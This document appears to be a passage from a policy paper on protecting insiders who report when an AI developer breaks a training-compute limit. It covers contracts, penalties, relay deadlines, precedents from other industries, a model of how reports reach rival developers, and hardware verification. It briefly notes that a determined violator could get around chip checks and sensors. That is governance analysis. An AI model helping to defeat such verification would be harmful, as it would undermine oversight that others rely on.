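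She should be free to go to court instead of arbitrating. Sarbanes-Oxley bars employers from using an agreement signed before a dispute to force retaliation claims under the Act into arbitration, and S. 1792 would do the same for claims under the bill. The arbitrator should report the outcome to B and the verifier, since A could otherwise use the privacy of arbitration to hide repeated retaliation.

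The contract could also let the verifier or an employees' organisation bring a case. In 2016, two global unions brought arbitration cases under the Bangladesh Accord, a factory safety agreement, against two clothing brands that they said had failed to get suppliers' factories repaired. Both cases ended in settlements, one of them worth $2.3 million. They show that an organisation can enforce a private safety agreement against a large company without relying on an individual worker to sue, though neither case was about retaliation.

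### A financial penalty

Having to compensate one engineer is unlikely to deter a frontier developer. Gitau and colleagues argue that a $600,000 payout means little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. The payout would equal 0.01% of that spending. They propose a statutory fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation.

A and B might not be able to use the same figure in their contract. California courts can refuse to enforce an agreed payment that was unreasonable when the parties signed, and English courts reject one that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. A and B should therefore record why the sum is reasonable. For example, retaliation against one insider could silence others, and B might then keep limiting its training for years, relying on a promise that A had broken.

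A should deposit the money with an independent bank in advance, so that nobody has to collect it from A after a dispute. Neither B nor the verifier should receive it, because each would then have a financial reason to find A guilty. The money could instead go to a fund that pays whistleblowers' legal costs.

### The duty to relay

The verifier should have to relay suspected violations of law to the government. A might fire the engineer before the verifier relays her report, so the channel could let her send it to the verifier and the attorney general at the same time.

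If an insider reports only to the verifier, the contract should set a deadline, such as the 72 hours in Anthropic's draft bill, for the verifier to relay her report to the attorney general. The verifier should confirm to her when it has done so. If she receives no confirmation by the deadline, she can write to the attorney general herself.

The verifier should also tell B about a confirmed breach even if the breach wasn't illegal, but it should ask the engineer before sharing details that could identify her.

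### How private bodies elsewhere punish retaliation

Private organisations in several industries already forbid retaliation against people who report to them, but they differ greatly in how they enforce the ban.

The Joint Commission requires accredited hospitals to tell staff that they can report safety concerns to it, and forbids disciplinary or punitive action against those who do. It enforces its requirements through accreditation, which many hospitals use to show that they meet the conditions for treating Medicare patients. The rule against retaliation doesn't specify a penalty, but the same chapter sets out consequences for some paperwork failures. A hospital that is consistently late in submitting data must undergo a follow-up survey, and one that doesn't report a change of ownership within 30 days can be denied accreditation.

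Anti-doping rules in sport punish individuals who retaliate. Article 2.11 of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) code makes it a violation to threaten or retaliate against someone who reports doping in good faith. Athletes, coaches, officials and some employees of sports bodies accept the code as a condition of taking part in sport. The article covers reports made to WADA, which is a private foundation, and to others such as anti-doping organisations and law enforcement. An anti-doping organisation brings the case and must prove it to the "comfortable satisfaction" of a hearing panel, a standard between the usual civil and criminal ones. According to the US Anti-Doping Agency's *2022 Whistleblower Policy* (2022), the punishment ranges from a two-year ban to a lifetime one. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* keeps the article.

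These two bodies' rulebooks don't record how many complaints the bodies receive or how many people they punish for retaliation, so the rulebooks are more useful as drafting models than as evidence of deterrence.

AI developers would find it hard to copy the bans. If A and B agreed not to hire any manager who had retaliated against an insider, the agreement might violate antitrust law, since the US Justice Department has prosecuted companies for agreeing not to hire each other's staff. Each developer could more safely promise to discipline its own managers who retaliate and remove them from roles that involve safety commitments.

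More evidence comes from the Accord, which about 200 brands and unions signed in 2013 after the Rana Plaza factory complex in Bangladesh collapsed and killed about 1,100 people. Prothom Alo's *Complaints about safety in Bangladesh factories hit high* describes the agreement as legally binding and says it covered almost 1,700 factories. Brands had to be willing to stop buying from suppliers that refused to take part.

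Workers could complain anonymously to the Accord's staff. *Calling for Remedy* (2019), a review by the International Labor Rights Forum, compared this channel with the government's. The Accord had received 1,329 complaints, 917 of them about health and safety, while the state inspectorate's database showed 25 since 2014, none of them about workplace safety. The inspectorate didn't allow anonymous complaints, which may explain part of the difference. The Forum was campaigning for the Accord to continue, but the gap is so large that it probably reflects real differences in how much workers trusted or knew about the two channels.

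Not every complaint led to a remedy. *Complaints about safety in Bangladesh factories hit a high in 2018* (Karim, 2019) reports that workers filed a record 662 complaints in 2018, and that the Accord said it had resolved about a third of those it had received. By November 2025, the total had passed 4,000 safety and health complaints, according to the International Accord's *Expansion of the Worker Complaints Mechanism in Bangladesh* (2025).

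The Accord's staff had a policy of always acting when they learned of retaliation. ILRF found that many workers fired for raising concerns got their jobs back, and would not have without the Accord. Some workers still didn't feel safe. RSC's *Archive of complaints closed by Accord* includes a complaint from a worker who had asked to stay employed at the factory and then withdrew the complaint for fear of retaliation.

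The RMG Sustainability Council (RSC), which brands, unions and factory owners govern together, has run the complaint channel since 2020. It planned to accept complaints on more subjects, such as wages, but the International Accord announced in February 2026 that the expansion was on hold. Factory owners had a say in the decision. Just Style reported that their trade association was discussing the change with the council's leaders before a board meeting. An industry forum that received reports about its own members could face similar delays.

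The Fair Food Program, which protects farmworkers in the United States, has the strongest sanctions of the four. Fourteen large food companies have signed binding agreements with a workers' organisation to stop buying from any farm that the programme suspends. The Fair Food Standards Council, which runs the hotline and audits the farms, received 4,302 hotline complaints, 3,919 of them apparently from workers on participating farms. It resolved 54% of cases within two weeks and another 19% within a month. These figures come from the council's own *2024 State of the Program Report* (2025).

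Auditors interview at least half the workers present at each farm location, so they can find retaliation that nobody has reported. They found none on 91% of farms after four seasons in the programme. On the rest, the retaliation involved one or two supervisors and no dismissals, and the farms had to take corrective action. Nearly all suspensions came in the first three seasons, and there have been none since 2019. Farms can challenge the Fair Food Standards Council's proposed remedies in arbitration, but only one has.

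These are the programme's own figures, and farms that join may be more willing to change than those that don't. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if farms believed they would lose their biggest customers for breaking the rules.

### A company that breaks both promises

A developer that secretly exceeds a training limit may also be willing to break its promise not to retaliate. It might even have a stronger motive to break that promise, because firing one engineer could keep the first breach hidden.

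But A would find it harder to hide retaliation from the engineer than to hide the oversized run from B, because she will know that she has lost her job. If she has already reported to the verifier, the verifier will know that A had a possible motive. A might still disguise the punishment as a poor performance review or a reorganisation.

The promise is therefore most credible if the consequences of breaking it don't depend on A's cooperation. A penalty that A has already deposited is better than one it has to pay later, and if a dispute is long, temporary relief removes some of the benefit A gets from firing her.

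A and B could also make retaliation trigger an inspection:

1. A sends the verifier a monthly list of everyone it has dismissed, demoted or moved to another team.
2. The verifier compares the list with its confidential record of people who have reported.
3. If a name appears on both, the verifier can immediately inspect A's training records for the past year, without explaining why.

Firing the engineer would then make A more likely to get caught. The verifier should also carry out some inspections at random, so that A can't infer from an inspection that someone on its latest list had reported. This clause addresses A's main reason for retaliating, so it could be more useful than a larger fine.

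The Fair Food Program's main sanction, buyers' refusal to purchase a farm's tomatoes, would be difficult to reproduce because B doesn't buy anything from A. Large customers or insurers could make their contracts with A conditional on its treatment of insiders. Cloud providers have more power over A, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI, and a joint refusal to supply a competitor could violate antitrust law.

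A could still leave the agreement, so the contract should require several months' notice and keep protecting anyone who reports before that period ends. The notice would also warn B that it might soon be unable to rely on A's limit.

### The limits of a contract

A private agreement doesn't bind prosecutors. A's consent would make a trade secret prosecution very difficult, but it can't authorise the engineer to reveal classified information or to send technology abroad in breach of export controls. A court could also order the verifier to hand over her report in an unrelated lawsuit, whatever the contract says about confidentiality.

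People and companies that haven't signed keep all their rights. A customer could sue over its data, and another developer could refuse to hire the insider because she had reported A. If a new owner bought A's business without taking on its contracts, it might not have to keep A's promises, so A should agree not to sell the business unless the buyer accepts them.

The contract also can't add the verifier to the list of recipients in an American statute. If the company breaks its promise, the engineer may have a claim for breach of contract, but not the double back pay or government investigation that a statute could provide.

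Finally, a court might find that the training limit itself violates antitrust law. If A's promises to its staff were part of the same agreement, A could argue that they were unenforceable too. The companies should put those promises in separate contracts with their employees and state that they remain in force even if a court strikes down the limit.

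## What this means for verification that relies on insiders

Several proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on insiders to reveal violations that outsiders would miss. Most concern agreements between countries, but developers could use the same idea in a mutual-verification scheme, in which companies that made the same commitment check one another's compliance. For such a scheme to work, the companies relying on the commitment must learn of breaches. But the engineer has the most legal protection when she reports to officials, who may be unable or unwilling to tell B.

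### From disarmament treaties to AI agreements

During the Cold War, some supporters of disarmament argued that ordinary citizens could help inspectors find hidden weapons. The physicist Joseph Rotblat developed this idea under the name "societal verification". He proposed that each country joining a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons should pass a law giving its citizens the right and duty to report violations to an international authority. Such a law would settle who could receive a report by naming an outside body.

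Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to AI in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They grouped whistleblowers with satellite images and customs data as sources of evidence that one government can use without another's permission. They suggested that governments offer insiders job protection, legal support, anonymous reporting channels and payment for verified information. Their precedent was the SEC's reward programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people received $83 million through it after revealing that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money.

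In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) assume that the insider's own government may be hostile. They propose asylum for people who expose violations, and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. They think countries could set up such programmes in less than a year.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give much more detail. They describe six layers of verification: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, could detect violations by itself. If A and B adopted the whistleblower layer, it would work roughly like this:

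1. A declares the size of each training run to a private verifier.
2. A regularly sends the relevant staff to an office that the verifier controls. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so A can't tell from the visits who reported something.
3. Each employee privately checks the declarations about her own work. The engineer may know how large a run was without knowing that A declared a smaller figure.
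4. She tells the verifier if a declaration is false, within limits that A and the verifier have agreed in advance. The limits would rule out handing over models, data or code outside a secure system.

This plan protects the engineer partly by keeping her identity secret, which helps even where the law doesn't protect her. Secrecy would help less if only two or three people knew the true figure.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also discusses inspectors and access to staff, but its main proposals rely on computer hardware. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied whistleblowers from 15 industries and concluded that programmes will be more effective if they offer financial rewards, protection and anonymous reporting. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice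 Guide* (2026) treats an agency with the power to act on reports as equally important.

All these proposals depend on protection that insiders don't yet have. A government can change its law when it signs a treaty, but a developer can only promise by contract not to retaliate.

### The routing problem

Suppose the engineer reports the oversized run to California's attorney general. In SB 53, the California Legislature set rules for reports from covered employees, the staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents:

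- The attorney general may send the reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.
- The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so B can't get them by filing a request.
- From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must give the Legislature and the governor an annual summary of the reports, with anonymised and combined information. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or an employee's confidentiality.

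None of these rules mentions rival developers, industry forums or private verifiers. They don't expressly forbid the attorney general from telling B, and an exemption from a public records law normally lets an agency withhold a document without requiring it to. But the list of permitted recipients suggests that the Legislature didn't expect the reports to go to anyone else, and a cautious attorney general would probably keep to that list. A's breach might appear in the annual summary as a complaint about an unnamed developer.

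The engineer probably isn't a covered employee, so California's general rules would apply to her report. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the attorney general must refer calls to the state's whistleblower hotline to the appropriate government authority. Section 1102.7 of the Labor Code requires officials to keep the information confidential during the initial review, including the names of the caller and her employer. LawAI's objection that the external channels have no confidentiality requirements therefore seems too strong. Confidentiality is good for the engineer, but it also keeps the news from B.

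B could still find out if the attorney general sued A, because court complaints are normally public. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. But the attorney general would need evidence of a violation and would have to decide the case was worth bringing. According to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, the office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert, who should help it interpret the training logs. Even so, an investigation could take months, and B might go on limiting its own training in the meantime.

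The engineer in Dublin would have a similar problem. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the authorities that enforce it to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so the AI Office couldn't simply forward her logs to B.

### The chance that B finds out

A simple calculation shows how much the route can matter. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose n insiders know about the breach. Each reports it with probability q, and each report reaches B with probability r. The chance that a particular insider gets the news to B is qr, so the chance that she doesn't is 1 − qr. If the insiders act independently, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − qr)ⁿ. The chance that B finds out is therefore:

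1 − (1 − qr)ⁿ

Take 20 insiders and three possible routes:

- They can go directly to B without legal protection. Few take the risk, so q is 2%, but every report arrives, so r is 100%. B has about a 33% chance of finding out.
- They can go to a regulator with legal protection. This raises q to 10%, but only a fifth of the reports reach B. The chance is again about 33%, because qr is 2% on both routes.
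- They can go to a protected recipient that always tells B. With q at 10% and r at 100%, the chance rises to about 88%.

So protection could make insiders five times as likely to report and still do nothing for B.

The regulator's figure is probably too high. The formula gives each report a separate chance of reaching B, but the same office would handle all of them under the same confidentiality rules. If its lawyers decide it can't tell B about the first report, they will probably decide the same about the second. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the office is willing to tell B anything. B's chance of finding out is then r × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ), or about 18%, and it can't exceed 20% however many insiders come forward.

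The table shows how these results change with the number of insiders, n. The largest value in the table, 85, is Baker and colleagues' count of the core contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-4. Their counts for Llama 3 and Gemini were 222 and 712. Not everyone who works on a model would know that it had broken a limit, so n could be much smaller than these totals.

| Route | 5 insiders | 20 insiders | 85 insiders |
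|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to B, unprotected | 10% | 33% | 82% |
| Regulator, separate decision on each report | 10% | 33% | 82% |
| Regulator, one decision for all reports | 8% | 18% | 20% |
| Protected recipient that always tells B | 41% | 88% | Over 99% |

A can lower n by telling only a small, trusted team the true size of the run. For B to have a 90% chance of finding out, each of 20 insiders would need about an 11% chance of getting the news to B. If only five knew, each would need about a 37% chance.

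Automation could also reduce n. Baker and colleagues expect that companies may need fewer engineers as AI systems take over the work, though people might still run the companies, maintain the data centres and oversee the systems. They suggest requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and try to report them. A could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it would then know what A was planning.

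Fear can silence many insiders at once, which breaks the assumption that they act independently. Suppose A has frightened everyone into silence half the time, perhaps by making an example of one employee, and q is 20% the rest of the time. Then q still averages 10%, but with 20 insiders and a recipient that always tells B, the chance that B finds out falls from 88% to 49%. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers could have frightened their colleagues in this way, whatever the company's reasons were.

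More reporting can also mean more false alarms. Suppose A breaks the limit in one year out of ten, and in each year when it keeps its promise, each of the 20 insiders has a 0.5% chance of mistakenly reporting a breach, for instance after misreading a log. B would hear at least one false accusation in about 9.5% of the years when A kept its promise. Even with the best of the three routes, A would have broken the limit in only about half of the years when B heard an accusation. If B abandons its own limit after every accusation, that could be worse than having no reports.

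A verifier could make the reports much more useful by checking them against A's records first. If it screened out nine in ten of these false alarms and didn't reject any real breaches, about 91% of the accusations that reached B would be correct. Baker and colleagues similarly propose rewarding insiders only when someone can independently confirm their allegations.

### Whether protection makes people report

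The example assumes that legal protection raises q from 2% to 10%. There is some evidence that people report more when retaliation would harm them less, but we can't infer from it how large the effect would be at an AI company.

*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that when unemployment benefits in the United States rose, making it less costly to lose a job, workers filed more complaints with the federal workplace safety agency. Legal protection should have a similar effect, though perhaps a weaker one, because a lawsuit can take years and the employee might lose. LawAI points out that California's fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000 per violation, although the employee can also sue for damages.

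Rewards may do more than legal protection to encourage reporting. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where insiders can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs in many other ways, so rewards might not explain the whole gap.

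It would be hard to offer the engineer a comparable reward. SB 53 doesn't provide one, and even if California paid her 30% of the maximum penalty, she would receive only $300,000. A typical Anthropic engineer earns much more than that in a year, according to figures cited by Gitau and colleagues. If A has broken only a voluntary promise, there is no penalty to share.

Beri and Baker's 30 cases can help policymakers understand why people come forward, but they can't show how many stay silent, because everyone in the sample blew the whistle. The cases also date from 1978 to 2020, before the current AI industry developed.

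A survey of US federal employees suggests that q may depend on r. In 2010, the Merit Systems Protection Board asked tens of thousands of them what would affect their decision to report wrongdoing. They cared more about whether their agency would act on the report than about the consequences for themselves. If AI company staff feel the same way, the engineer is less likely to report to a regulator when she expects it to do nothing for B. The routing problem would then reduce the number of reports as well as their usefulness.

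There is much less evidence about AI company staff. The people who signed the *Right to Warn* letter were clearly worried about retaliation, but they weren't a representative sample. A survey of employees would have problems too, because the most frightened might not answer and the rest might overestimate their own courage. Until there is better evidence, comparing routes across a range of values for q makes more sense than relying on any single figure.

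### Four designs compared

The four main designs for a mutual-verification scheme differ in who receives the engineer's report and what happens to it next.

| Design | Legal protection now | Speed | Relay to B | Main risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to a regulator only | Strongest, if the report fits a statute | Probably months | Discretionary at best | Low, because officials have little to gain |
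| Verifier as an authorised channel | Mainly contractual in the US; possibly statutory in Britain | Days or weeks | Reliable if the agreement requires it | A chooses or pressures a lenient verifier |
| Verifier that must notify the government | As above, with a better argument under some US statutes | Days, if there is a deadline | Needs a separate duty to tell B | A tells the verifier less |
| Direct report to B | Almost none in the US; possible in Britain | Immediate | Complete for B, uncertain for other parties | Leaked secrets and false accusations |

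The regulator-only design is closest to current American law. It makes sense when the main aim is to punish a violation or prevent an immediate danger, since officials can demand records and go to court. It is a poor way to reassure B, because B can't tell whether the regulator has received no complaints or has received some it can't discuss.

An authorised verifier can check the logs and give B an answer much sooner. But the engineer would depend heavily on A's contract, and A would have a say in choosing the verifier. If the verifier must also notify the government, she has a stronger claim that she caused her report to reach an official. But A might respond by showing the verifier less, and a duty to notify the government only of violations of law wouldn't cover breaches of a purely voluntary limit.

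Reporting directly to B would be fastest, but B might not share the report. Suppose a third developer, C, has accepted the same limit. When B learns A has cheated, it could quietly exceed the limit too and let C go on complying. B's silence would then harm C almost as much as A's breach. Direct reporting also adds to the antitrust risk.

The third design looks best, provided the verifier must also tell every party whether A kept its promise. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further. Its technical body would give the United States and China all the information it received or generated, so that each could make its own assessment. Two governments that distrust each other might insist on this, but A could hardly accept it if B would receive A's training methods. B needs only a finding on whether A exceeded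 the limit and, if so, by roughly how much.

Even a fast verifier may hear about the problem after A does. *Call on AI Companies* cites SEC data showing that three-quarters of whistleblower award recipients had first tried to raise the problem inside their organisations, and the engineer would probably do the same. That would give A time to correct a mistake, but also to alter records or find out who else knows. The verifier could reduce the risk of altered records by requiring A to preserve its training records automatically, before anyone complains.

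### Technical checks

Legal protection would matter less if B could verify A's training without relying on A's employees. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an ideal scheme would show each party whether the other is following the rules while keeping both parties' most important secrets safe. For example, sensors could measure the power that A's chips used, and software could estimate the amount of computing and show B only whether it was within the limit. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing companies to reveal their secrets.

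These methods have a clear advantage over insiders as n falls, because a project's chips use power however few people run it. If five loyal employees can run a project with the help of AI systems, a better statute or a faster relay may not be enough.

Many of the tools aren't ready, though. Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that countries couldn't yet verify compliance with rules on data centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined violator could probably get around chip-based checks and external sensors until researchers solve several open problems. Power measurements also have a margin of error, so A might be able to exceed the limit slightly without B noticing.

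Insiders can also make the technical checks more reliable. To defeat the sensors, A might need staff to tamper with equipment, hide a flaw in a chip or disguise the training run as something else, and any of them could report it. A technical check can increase n, because a secret that five managers could have kept might now also involve hardware specialists and data centre staff.

Some commitments are also much harder to check with hardware than a training limit is. A power sensor can't show whether A's executives overruled their safety team, or whether A told employees what to say to an embedded evaluator. Checking promises about a developer's internal conduct will probably require insiders for much longer, and those insiders will need to report to someone who can both protect them and tell the other parties.
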